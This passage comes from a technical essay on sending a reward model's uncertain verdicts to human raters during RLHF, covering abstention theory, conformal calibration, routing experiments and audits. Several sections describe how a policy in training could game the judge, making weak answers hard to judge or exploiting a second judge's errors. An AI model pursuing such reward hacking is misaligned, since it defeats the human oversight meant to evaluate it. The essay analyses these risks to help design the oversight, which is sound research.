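After two questions, the judge can decide every later pair without error. It asks a person only when the remaining rules disagree, so each human label rules out at least one of them. The judge therefore asks at most three questions when it starts with four rules, and at most |H| − 1 when it starts with |H| rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error system works the same way, but its limit on abstentions holds only if the cases come from a fixed distribution.

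With 1,000 rules, the judge needs at most 999 human judgments to avoid all errors. An adversary may be able to force all 999 by choosing pairs on which only one remaining rule disagrees with the others. If the judge could instead follow the majority of the remaining rules and learn of its errors, each error would rule out at least half of those rules, so it would make at most nine errors.

The limit can grow much faster than the number of features in a rule. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it has every feature on an unknown list, drawn from 40 possible features. A learner that guesses "unacceptable" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, because each mistake reveals features that can't be on the list. A learner that isn't allowed to guess also has to ask about unacceptable answers, which reveal much less. According to Li and colleagues, it may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions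 for *n* features, or about a million for 40.

For some infinite collections, the number of questions still has a limit. If the reward lead is a weighted sum of *d* features and people can report it exactly, *d* questions are enough. The judge can compute the lead on any pair whose features are a linear combination of those on earlier pairs, and it hands the rest to people. But people usually just pick the better answer. Suppose they prefer A to B whenever A's extra detail, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below some unknown threshold. The adversary can keep choosing pairs between the highest value at which people picked A and the lowest at which they picked B. People's earlier choices don't determine which answer they prefer on those pairs, so the number of questions has no limit.

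Noise also raises the cost. To estimate what share of people prefer A on a single kind of pair, within ε and with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

labels. For an accuracy of 10 percentage points and δ = 0.1, this is 150 labels. For a weighted sum of *d* features with noisy reports, the limit rises from *d* to the order of d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Comparing the new answers with the old ones

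Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow some errors and use a batch of unlabelled new cases to decide which ones to reject. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

1. Train a judge that agrees with all the labelled old pairs.
2. Search for another rule that also fits every old label but disagrees with the judge on many of the new pairs.
3. Reject every pair on which the two disagree, then search again among the remaining pairs.
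4. Stop when no such rule disagrees with the judge on more than a share ε of the new pairs.

If half of the new answers are long bulleted lists and the old labels are consistent with two opposite verdicts on such lists, Rejectron rejects them all. A confidence threshold set in advance can't do this, because it is applied to one pair at a time. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an adversary who finds one input that the model gets wrong with high confidence can fill the test set with copies of it.

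The limit on errors follows from the search. The true rule fits all the old labels, so it is one of the rules that Rejectron searches. If the judge accepted and got wrong more than a fraction ε of the new pairs, the true rule would disagree with it on those pairs, and the search would continue. Rejectron also never rejects an old pair, so it rarely rejects new pairs from the same source.

With *n* old and *n* new pairs, both the share of new pairs that are accepted errors and the share of ordinary pairs that Rejectron rejects are, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

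√((2d/n) log₂(2n)) + log₂(1/δ)/n

Here *d* is the *VC dimension* of the collection of rules, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. It measures how flexible the collection is. The adversary may choose the new pairs after seeing the judge and its training data, much as a policy in training can exploit a fixed reward model.

With 500 labelled pairs and δ = 0.1, the bound is 21% for a VC dimension of 1 and 64% for a VC dimension of 10. Lowering it to 10% takes about 2,500 labelled pairs in the first case and 32,000 in the second. A better algorithm can't help much, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some collections, any method must have errors and rejections on the order of √(d/n).

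This bound limits accepted errors as a share of all new pairs, not of accepted pairs. It doesn't limit the number of human judgments. If the adversary replaces 70% of the pairs, Rejectron may reject all of them, plus its usual share of the rest.

In one test on handwritten letters, the adversary repeated examples that the classifier had got wrong. In another, the training set had only lower-case letters and the test set also had capitals. A version of the method that chooses what to reject without using training labels kept accuracy high in both tests. It rejected mostly the repeated mistakes in the first test and mostly capitals in the second.

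### Putting a price on each rejection

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gets a better bound by returning to Chow's penalties, of 1 for a wrong verdict and *c* for an abstention. Its method considers every rule that fits the old labels and chooses abstentions to minimize the highest penalty any of these rules could lead to.

Suppose 100 rules fit the old labels, and each disagrees with the judge on a different one of 100 new pairs. A learner that may never be wrong has to escalate all 100 pairs, for a total loss of 20 if *c* is 0.2. But only one rule can be true, so accepting all 100 verdicts leads to at most one error and a loss of at most 1, which is why Kalai and Kanade's learner accepts them.

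They prove that the expected cost per new pair is at most

c × distance + 2d log₂(3n)/n

where the distance between the old and new distributions ranges from 0, if they are the same, to 1, if they have no overlap. The second term falls with 1/n instead of 1/√n. With a distance of 0.5, 500 labelled pairs and a VC dimension of 1, the bound is 0.14, compared with 0.2 for sending every pair to people. With a VC dimension of 10 it is 0.52, so the developer would do better to escalate everything.

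If no pair's likelihood ratio exceeds *k*, the first term disappears and the second becomes *k* times as large. Enough old labels can then make escalation unnecessary. For two answers from best-of-4 sampling, *k* is at most 16. With a VC dimension of 1, the bound is 0.68 for 500 labelled pairs and 0.011 for 50,000.

### Ordinary and planted cases in one stream

Rejectron and the method of Kalai and Kanade need a whole batch of new pairs before they can decide which to reject. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers pairs that arrive one at a time. Some are ordinary pairs from a fixed distribution, and an adversary plants the rest. The judge learns the correct label after each pair but never learns which pairs were planted. Its total error is the number of wrong verdicts plus the number of ordinary pairs on which it abstains,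 so abstaining on a planted pair adds no error.

The example with an unknown limit on detail shows how this helps. Suppose the judge knows how ordinary pairs are distributed, and 1,000 pairs will arrive. When a pair falls in the uncertain range, the judge gives the verdict that, if correct, would leave more ordinary pairs uncertain. If that verdict is wrong, at most half of the ordinary pairs that were uncertain remain so. After at most ten errors, less than one ordinary pair in 1,000 falls in the uncertain range. The judge can then abstain on everything in that range and expect to abstain on only about one ordinary pair, however many pairs the adversary plants.

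Goel and colleagues prove that, for collections with VC dimension *d*, the total error over *T* pairs is on the order of d² log T. Without abstention, the adversary could force an unlimited number of errors even in the one-limit example. Learning theorists call the number of errors an adversary can force on the best possible learner the *Littlestone dimension*, and it is often infinite even when the VC dimension is small.

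If the judge doesn't know the distribution of ordinary pairs, the total error grows much faster. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that it can be at least on the order of √T, even with a VC dimension of 1. Over a million pairs, √T is 1,000, while log T is about 14. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every collection with a finite VC dimension. The method can trade wrong verdicts against unnecessary abstentions, and it keeps both to about T^(3/4), ignoring other factors, which is about 32,000 over a million pairs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) has since found the best possible trade-off.

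Those results for general collections apply when the adversary fixes the planted pairs in advance. A policy in training reacts to the judge's verdicts, and the known methods handle such adversaries only for some collections, including linear classifiers. A developer also has to pay for every escalated pair, including the planted ones, which this theory lets the judge escalate without penalty. If training changes all of the policy's answers, no ordinary pairs are left, so a judge that escalates everything has a total error of zero.

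### When a single mistake can be fatal

An error rate of 1% may be fine for judging essay style but not for approving dangerous instructions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can act alone or ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances over *T* rounds. It never sees the chances and learns only what the mentor would do when it asks. For a reward model, the action would be a verdict and the mentor a human rater.

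The first result is that an agent that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds *T* grows, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so asking about one section gives the agent no information about the others.

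Suppose there are a million rounds, 30,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 29,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. In the construction, a wrong action has on average a 1 in 120,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent takes about 483,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 2%.

The agent can do much better under three conditions:

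- The mentor's policy belongs to a known collection that is simple enough to learn. Either the collection has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the adversary can't concentrate the inputs too tightly on a few points.
- An action that is right for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. If the inputs are a distance *s* apart, using the mentor's action for the other input adds at most L × s to the risk, for some constant *L*.
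- The mentor always follows the same policy and answers whenever asked.

The agent assigns a weight to each candidate policy and lowers that weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. In each round, it usually picks a policy at random according to the weights. It asks the mentor in a small random share of rounds, and also whenever the input is far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the proposed action. The weights limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

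Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, with the gap shrinking in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe an input. The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Both rates, including the second as shown in the table, leave out other factors that can be large.

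| Dimensions | Share of questions over a million rounds | Rounds needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 72% | 10⁴² |
| 100 | 97% | 10⁴⁰² |

The result therefore shows that an agent can learn safely while asking questions less and less often, but it would save almost no human work on inputs as complex as text. It also compares the agent only with its mentor, so the agent may approve a dangerous answer if the mentor would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their environment. Both the loss relative to the mentor and the number of questions grow more slowly than *T*.

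### Adjusting the threshold after every label

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about either the inputs or the labels. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with the ordinary conformal cut-off and change its level after each case:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate used to set the cut-off for pair *t*, and γ is the step size. The error err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the human label and 0 if it didn't. With a 10% target and the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next cut-off more cautious, and a hit raises α_t by 0.0005.

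They prove that over any sequence of *T* pairs,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If α_t falls below zero, the prediction set includes both labels, so it can't miss and α_t rises again. If α_t goes above one, the set is empty, so it always misses and α_t falls. Since α_t stays close to the range from 0 to 1, its upward and downward steps must nearly balance, so the average miss rate must be near the target. With a starting level of 0.1, the bound on the gap between the average miss rate and the target is 36 percentage points after 500 pairs and one point after 18,100.

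Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting how much daily stock prices would fluctuate. Over two-year periods, its coverage differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain. A version with a fixed level fell well below 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

A guarantee on the long-run average error rate still allows errors to cluster. For example, the judge could give 90 correct verdicts in a row and then make ten confident mistakes after the policy finds a weakness.

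| Pairs | Misses | α_t at the start | α_t at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 90 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| 91 to 100 | 10 | 0.145 | 0.100 |

The average miss rate is exactly 10%, and α_t is back where it started, so the same thing can happen in every later block of 100. If those ten pairs are the only ones about dangerous instructions, the judge gets all of them wrong while meeting its target. A larger step size would make the threshold react sooner but also swing more between cautious and lenient.

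A useless predictor can meet the target too. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) gives the example of one that randomly returns an empty set 10% of the time and a set of all possible labels otherwise. An escalation system would send both kinds of set to people, so people would make every judgment.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes long-run coverage as generally the best guarantee possible on arbitrary sequences. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) finds that a method can keep average coverage within about 1/√T of the target and still match split conformal prediction when the pairs come from a fixed distribution. Tighter limits can do harm by making coverage swing from one moment to the next. One way to loosen the limit is to use steps that shrink over time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024)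 proves that with steps proportional to 1/√t, for example, the gap between average coverage and the target still shrinks at a rate of 1/√T.

The method needs the correct label after every pair, including those the judge decides alone. A developer who has all these labels no longer needs the judge's verdicts.

### Do the assumptions fit a large reward model?

The next table compares what each method assumes and how many human judgments it may require.

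| Method | Main assumption | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A rule from a known collection explains every label | At most one fewer than the number of rules |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | The same, with a small VC dimension | Old labels, plus up to every new pair |
| Kalai and Kanade | The same | Old labels, plus up to every new pair, at a bounded total cost |
| Goel and colleagues | The same, and a known distribution of ordinary pairs | A label after every pair |
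| Plaut and colleagues | A learnable mentor, and similar inputs that call for similar actions | A shrinking share of rounds |
| Gibbs and Candès | None about the inputs or labels | A label after every pair |

All but the last depend on a simple rule. A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of the features in a neural network's last layer. Suppose there are 4,096 features, a common number for smaller language models, and some choice of weights would reproduce every human preference. Even if the rest of the network stayed fixed, the VC dimension for pairs could be 4,096. Rejectron would then require about 21 million labelled pairs for its bound to reach 10%.

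With 500 old pairs and 500 new ones, Rejectron would probably reject everything. If no pair's features are a combination of the others', 4,096 weights can produce any set of verdicts on 1,000 pairs. Some choice of weights therefore fits all 500 old labels and disagrees with the judge on all 500 new pairs, even if the policy hasn't changed. Kalai and Kanade's method would also escalate the whole batch, because the judge could be wrong on every pair the method accepted. Training the entire network makes the collection of rules even more flexible. Kalai and Kanade note that methods of this kind have been useful with neural networks in practice, but without theoretical guarantees.

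A developer could describe each pair with ten features instead of 4,096, but ten features are unlikely to explain every human choice. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule in the collection is wrong on a share η of both old and new pairs, no method can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η. For η = 5%, √η is about 22%.

The condition on similar inputs is also doubtful for text. Changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, yet a distance based on wording would treat the two versions as almost the same. Plaut and colleagues require only that some distance measure satisfy the condition, but the agent must be able to use that measure to recognize unfamiliar inputs. The reward model's features may not be good enough for this, given that a leading model scored below chance on the subtle differences in RM-Bench.

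Human mistakes cause a different kind of failure. In the example with four rules, a person who wrongly picked B on the first pair would rule out accuracy, the true rule. The judge would then follow politeness or sources with complete confidence. If each rater is wrong 16% of the time, as the agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers suggests, both answers to a pair of questions are right only 71% of the time. For a 90% chance of getting all 999 answers right, the developer would need a majority vote of 23 raters on each question, or about 23,000 judgments. This assumes the raters make independent mistakes.

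Raters may also take days to answer. Li and colleagues' limit on the number of questions assumes that each answer arrives before the next pair. If labels arrive once a week, the judge can't rule out any candidates between deliveries, and may escalate thousands of pairs that a single answer would have settled.

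## Running the rule while the policy is being trained

Slow human judgments cause more trouble during reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps changing while people work. By the time they finish, the policy may no longer write answers like the ones they judged. The developer also has to decide what the policy should learn from a pair that nobody has judged yet, and this decision affects the answers the policy writes next.

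### One round of training

A training round with escalation has six steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model compares the answers in pairs, giving each pair a verdict and an uncertainty score.
3. Pairs with a score above the threshold go to another judge or to a person.
4. The training algorithm combines all the verdicts and updates the policy.
5. After many updates, the developer retrains the reward model on the new labels.
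6. The developer sets a new threshold for the new reward model.

Xu and colleagues built and tested the first four steps, using a stronger language model in place of people. They left retraining the reward model and sending pairs to people to future work.

### How a verdict changes the policy

Their reward model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and learned from 6,766 human-labelled pairs. It converts each pair into a list of 4,096 features, φ. After training, one more pass over the data produces a matrix Σ, which records how well the training pairs cover each combination of features. The uncertainty score is

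u = √(1 + 10 φᵀΣφ)

The term φᵀΣφ shrinks as the training data include more pairs with similar features. If *u* is above a threshold such as 1.3, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

The training algorithm, called RLOO, compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. It needs only the differences between their rewards:

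advantage of an answer = its average lead over the other answers

Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. Xu and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt, which gives six pairs. When DeepSeek-R1 judges a pair, its verdict replaces the reward model's score difference with 2 for the better answer and −2 for the worse one, or with 0 for a tie.

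For example, suppose the reward model puts one answer ahead of the other three by 1, 0.5 and 1.5. The answer's advantage is 1, so training would make it more probable. If the last pair is uncertain and DeepSeek-R1 prefers the other answer, the lead of 1.5 becomes −2. The advantage falls to −0.17, and training makes the answer slightly less probable instead.

### What routing gained

Xu and colleagues first tested the system on RM-Bench, without training a policy. They compared it with a system that sent the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 but chose them at random.

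| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Uncertainty routing sent 44.1% of the pairs to the better judge and raised accuracy by 13.9 percentage points. Random routing raised it by 9.1 points, so about two-thirds of the gain came from using a better judge and one-third from choosing which pairs to send. The uncertain pairs also took longer to judge, so the evaluation took 3,007 seconds with uncertainty routing and 2,615 with random routing.

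Xu and colleagues then trained policies on 19,456 prompts, which produced about 117,000 pairs. They tested the policies on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers to open-ended questions with those of an early version of GPT-4. The policy trained without routing won 28.1% of these comparisons. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%.

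These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. The reported intervals run from 27.6% to 31.7% for uncertainty routing and from 26.5% to 30.3% for random routing. Random routing of 6.4% of the pairs gave a lower win rate than no routing, at 26.5%, although DeepSeek-R1 is the better judge. Uncertainty routing did beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0. On MT-Bench, the best policy from each method had the same average score. The evidence that choosing uncertain pairs improves the accuracy of the verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves the trained policy.

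The share of pairs routed also depended heavily on where the pairs came from. A threshold of 1.3 sent 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 but only 9.0% of the pairs during policy training. RM-Bench varies the style of its answers, whereas the training pairs came from one model. A developer who used a benchmark to estimate how many human labels were needed could be wrong by a factor of about five.

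### Replacing the stronger model with people

Having people judge the 21,363 pairs that went to DeepSeek-R1 in the largest run would cost about $43,000 at $2 per judgment. The delay would be a bigger problem. Training used 76 batches of 256 prompts, with about 280 routed pairs per batch. At 200 requests a minute, DeepSeek-R1 could receive those pairs in under two minutes. If each batch had to wait for one of the weekly deliveries that Lambert describes, the run would take almost a year and a half.

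Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to keep the number of requests within the judge's capacity, so that training isn't delayed. But a threshold chosen this way no longer limits the error rate among accepted verdicts. If many difficult pairs arrive at once, the system would accept verdicts on more of them because the judge is at capacity.

Human work is easier to fit in before policy training starts. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method for labelling a fixed collection of pairs, whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from these labels. The method then checks how far the reward model agrees with each label:

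- If the reward model strongly agrees with a label, the method treats it as correct.
- If the reward model strongly disagrees, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
- People label the pairs just above that region, where the label is still likely to be wrong but the reward model's disagreement is weaker.

The corrected labels train the next reward model, and the process repeats. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues report that, on a dataset of dialogues and a dataset of summaries, they matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. Policies trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on the fully human-labelled data.

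Because the collection is fixed, the policy can't react to the selection of pairs. The method also leaves its most confident labels almost unchecked. People review a sample of under 0.1% of the data, or fewer than ten pairs in 10,000, from the region where the reward model and the labels agree most. If 10% of the labels in that region were wrong, even a sample of ten would contain no errors 35% of the time. The check is meant only to detect a serious mismatch between the language model's labels and people's preferences.

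### What the policy learns from a waiting pair

If training continues while people judge a pair, the algorithm needs a temporary value for it. The developer can assign the pair no reward, a cautious value or another judge's verdict. Each option gives the policy an incentive to seek or avoid escalation.

Suppose the policy can write the same answer in a familiar style, which the reward model judges correctly, or in an unfamiliar style, which it escalates. In the familiar style, a weak answer has a lead of −1 and a strong one has a lead of 1. The table shows how much the lead changes when the policy switches to the unfamiliar style.

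| Temporary value | Change for a weak answer | Change for a strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reward (a lead of 0) | +1 | −1 |
| Cautious value (a lead of −1.5) | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Verdict of a second judge that is right 80% of the time | −0.2 | +0.2 |

If answers handed to people earn no reward, a policy that can't solve a problem can gain by making its answer hard to judge. It could learn to write something the reward model doesn't recognize, and people would receive more and more poor answers.

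With a cautious value, the policy learns to avoid anything the reward model is unsure about. This keeps it close to the training data, where the reward model is more reliable, but it also discourages new kinds of answers that are better. People would then see few of those answers, so the reward model could not learn to recognize them. If the developer subtracts the penalty from each answer's score, it cancels out when all four answers to a prompt are equally unfamiliar, because RLOO uses only the differences between scores.

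The second judge in the table gives a lead of 2 or −2, as DeepSeek-R1 did. It is right 80% of the time, so a weak answer has an average lead of −1.2 and a strong one 1.2. Escalation then hardly affects the policy's incentives, but only while the second judge remains accurate. If the policy finds weak answers that the second judge prefers 60% of the time, their average lead rises to 0.4, and escalating them adds 1.4 points to their lead. The policy is optimizing against both judges, and it benefits most from weak answers that the first is uncertain about and the second wrongly prefers. Xu and colleagues tested only this option, so their results don't show how it compares with the other two.

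### When a small change in reward has a large effect

Research on question answering suggests that policies can react abruptly to such incentives. In this research, the model itself can reply "I don't know" and receives a fixed reward for doing so. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, studied a training method that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for abstaining. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so it should abstain when

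p < (1 + r) / 2

At r = −1, abstaining is never better than answering. At r = −0.9, abstaining is better only when the model has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly, so the share of questions it answers should fall only if many questions are that hard for it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of several values of *r*, on three sets of factual questions. At *r* = −1, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share they answered dropped abruptly, and further increases in *r* had little effect. Raising *r* from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the break-even probability from 25% to 75%, but the share answered fell only from 51.7% to 47.0% on the Natural Questions dataset and rose from 19.5% to 23.2% on PopQA.

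The reward gave better control in experiments in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025). It was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error, which makes abstaining worthwhile when confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). On mathematics problems, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34.4%. Values of λ in between gave useful intermediate results.

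Their experiments on logic puzzles were less stable. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training but on only 10% by step 300, so a developer who measured the abstention rate at step 80 would have badly misjudged the finished model.

Neither study trained a policy against a reward model that escalates pairs. Such a policy could get pairs escalated only by learning what makes the reward model unsure. But the temporary value of a waiting pair plays the same role as the reward for "I don't know", so a developer shouldn't assume that a small change to this value will have a small effect on the number of escalated pairs.

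Zhang and colleagues recommend training the model only to answer correctly, then setting a confidence threshold outside the model. At the same answer rate, the better of their two main confidence measures gave an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower on average than models trained to abstain, and a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. The threshold could also still be adjusted. This works for a finished policy, but during training the only way to remove the incentive completely is to wait for the human verdict.

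### Lowering the threshold step by step

The threshold can change the answers a policy writes. Lenders have a similar problem when applicants learn which applications get automatic approval and change theirs to qualify. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to choose a threshold under these conditions. "Performative" means that the predictions affect the data they are about.

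Their method starts with a threshold so strict that people review every case, which means that the model makes no errors alone. In each round, the developer labels a sample of cases that arose under the current threshold, then moves to the lowest threshold λ that satisfies

observed error + sampling margin + τ × (current threshold − λ) ≤ α

The error is measured at λ on the current sample. The last term allows for how people will react to the change, so it must be larger for larger steps. The rounds continue until the steps become very small.

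Li, Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the method uses meets the target α. The proof requires τ to be at least the data's true sensitivity, which is the most the distribution of losses can shift per unit change in the threshold. The sensitivity is usually unknown, so the developer has to estimate it from knowledge of the problem.

The method was tested on real credit records with simulated reactions. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that would get them automatic approval, and human reviewers received the remaining applications. With 2,000 labelled cases per round, the method kept errors within its 30% target when τ was above the sensitivity, which was at most 1.38 in this simulation. Some smaller values of τ, including 0.5, also worked.

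A 10% target leaves much less room. With 2,000 labels per round, δ = 0.1 and up to 100 rounds, a simple version of the sampling margin is 4.4 percentage points, which leaves 5.6 points for observed errors and the policy's reaction. If τ is 1, the first round can lower the threshold from 1 to 0.944 at best, and its labels cost $4,000.

Like conformal risk control, the method requires a monotone loss, so its guarantee covers errors as a share of all cases, not the error rate among accepted cases.

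The sensitivity assumption is doubtful for a policy in training. It requires the data to depend only on the current threshold, but a policy keeps changing even when the threshold stays the same. The policy may also react suddenly to a new threshold, much as answers dropped when Zhang and colleagues raised the abstention reward by 0.1, and no moderate value of τ would cover a jump like that.

### Errors that nobody labels

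If people label only escalated pairs, the developer learns nothing about the judge's errors on accepted ones. This is called the *selective labels* problem. In the earlier example with weak, sound and polished answers, the judge never escalates a pair that compares a polished answer with a sound one, so no person sees the pairs it gets wrong. Even at β = 1, when 75% of its accepted verdicts are wrong, no number of labels on escalated pairs would reveal the errors. Retraining on those labels also wouldn't teach the reward model that people prefer sound answers to polished ones, because none of the labeled pairs compares the two.

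The developer can find these errors with *audits*, which send randomly chosen accepted pairs to people anyway. Let p_i be the probability that the developer audits pair *i*. Each wrong verdict that an audit finds counts as 1/p_i errors:

estimated number of accepted errors = sum of 1/p_i over the wrong verdicts found

An audit finds a given error with probability p_i and then counts it 1/p_i times, so each error counts once on average. This is called *inverse-probability weighting*.

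Suppose the developer audits 200 of 10,000 accepted pairs, all with the same probability of 2%. Each error found counts as 50. If people disagree with 20 of the 200 verdicts, the estimate is 1,000 errors, or 10%. Its standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 2.1 percentage points

The 95% margin is about twice that, or roughly 4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 14%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 audits. To show that the rate is below 10% with the binomial test from earlier, the developer would have to find no more than 14 errors in 200 audits, an observed rate of 7%.

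Audits add little human work compared with escalation. At an acceptance rate of 60%, about 6,700 pairs are escalated for every 10,000 accepted, so 200 audits add only 3% to the human work. Running 1,000 audits would add 15% and reduce the margin to about 2 points.

The developer can also audit some kinds of answer more often. For example, if 1,000 of the 10,000 accepted pairs contain long bulleted lists, which were rare in the calibration set, the developer can audit a larger share of those pairs.

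| Kind of pair | Accepted | Audited | Errors found | Weight of each error | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lists | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Other | 9,000 | 100 | 5 | 90 | 450 |

The estimated error rate is 850 in 10,000, or 8.5%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 45 errors in 200 audits, or 22.5%. The overall margin is still about 4 points, but the developer also learns that the judge is wrong on about 40% of the long lists, give or take about 10 points. An ordinary random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 such pairs, so the margin for them would be about 21 points.

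Every accepted pair needs some chance of an audit. If the developer never audits verdicts with confidence above 99%, for example, the estimate leaves out the confident mistakes that optimization tends to produce.

The audits also have to use the same kind of human reference as the calibration set. Suppose the calibration labels are panel majorities, but a single rater who is wrong 16% of the time checks each audited pair. If the judge is wrong on 10% of accepted pairs and its mistakes are independent of the rater's, the rater will disagree with about 23% of its verdicts. The developer would wrongly conclude that the judge misses its target.

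### Retraining the reward model

Escalated and audited pairs are both useful for training, but together they are not a representative sample of the policy's output. In the example with 200 equal-probability audits, each escalated pair has a weight of 1, because people label all of them, and each audited pair has a weight of 50. With these weights, the nearly 6,900 labels have an effective sample size of only about 550. The developer can train without weights if the aim is to improve the reward model on uncertain pairs, but the model's errors on the labelled pairs will then be a poor guide to its errors overall.

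Retraining also makes the old threshold invalid, because the new reward model produces different scores and may rank the pairs differently. With the uncertainty score of Xu and colleagues, adding escalated pairs to the training data lowers *u* for similar pairs, and many of them fall below the old threshold of 1.3. The system then starts accepting pairs of a kind it used to escalate, before anyone has measured how often the new model gets them wrong.

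Zhang and colleagues found that training can make confidence scores less reliable even as it improves accuracy. They trained three language models to answer more questions correctly, which raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. But for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three measures of the model's confidence often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The performance of a small classifier that used the model's internal activations stayed fairly stable, probably because the researchers refitted it after training. These models answered questions rather than judging answers, but the same could happen to a reward model's confidence.

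The developer can rescore the same pairs and repeat the tests as long as the calibration labels are not used in training. For the guarantee to cover the new policy, the developer still needs likelihood ratios or new labels.

If the labels enter the training data, a large reward model could memorize all 500. Every threshold would then pass, and the judge would decide every pair alone, even if it were still wrong on 19% of new ones. Using the calibration set to choose between models causes a similar problem because, as Prinster and colleagues point out, it favours models whose risk is understated by chance in that set. A developer who trains five reward models and keeps the one that does best on the calibration set therefore needs a final test on untouched cases, like the one Chatrath and colleagues use.

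A simple way to collect fresh calibration labels is to draw 500 pairs at random from the new policy's output, before the judge scores them, and reserve their labels for calibration. At an acceptance rate of 60%, about 200 of these pairs would have gone to people anyway. Labeling the other 300 costs an extra $600.

Testing a new threshold in every round also requires a Bonferroni correction. With ten rounds and a 10% limit on the total risk of approving a bad threshold, each round can have a risk of only 1%. The binomial test then allows at most 18 errors among 300 accepted calibration pairs, instead of 22.

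### Deciding when to stop and recalibrate

Between recalibrations, the developer can use audits to check whether the accepted error rate has risen. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every week would cause too many false alarms. If each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 weeks is 64%. A *sequential test* lets the developer check after every audit while limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

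A simple version for a 10% target keeps a running score that starts at 1. When an audit finds a wrong verdict, the developer doubles the score. When it finds a correct one, the developer multiplies the score by 8/9. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the score has no tendency to rise. At a lower error rate, it tends to fall. The developer stops when the score reaches 20. If the error rate never exceeds 10%, the average score at the time of stopping can't exceed 1, so the score can reach 20 in at most one run out of 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however many audits there are.

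The next table applies this test to the example with polished answers. It shows roughly how many audits the test would need if the error rate jumped to each level at the start.

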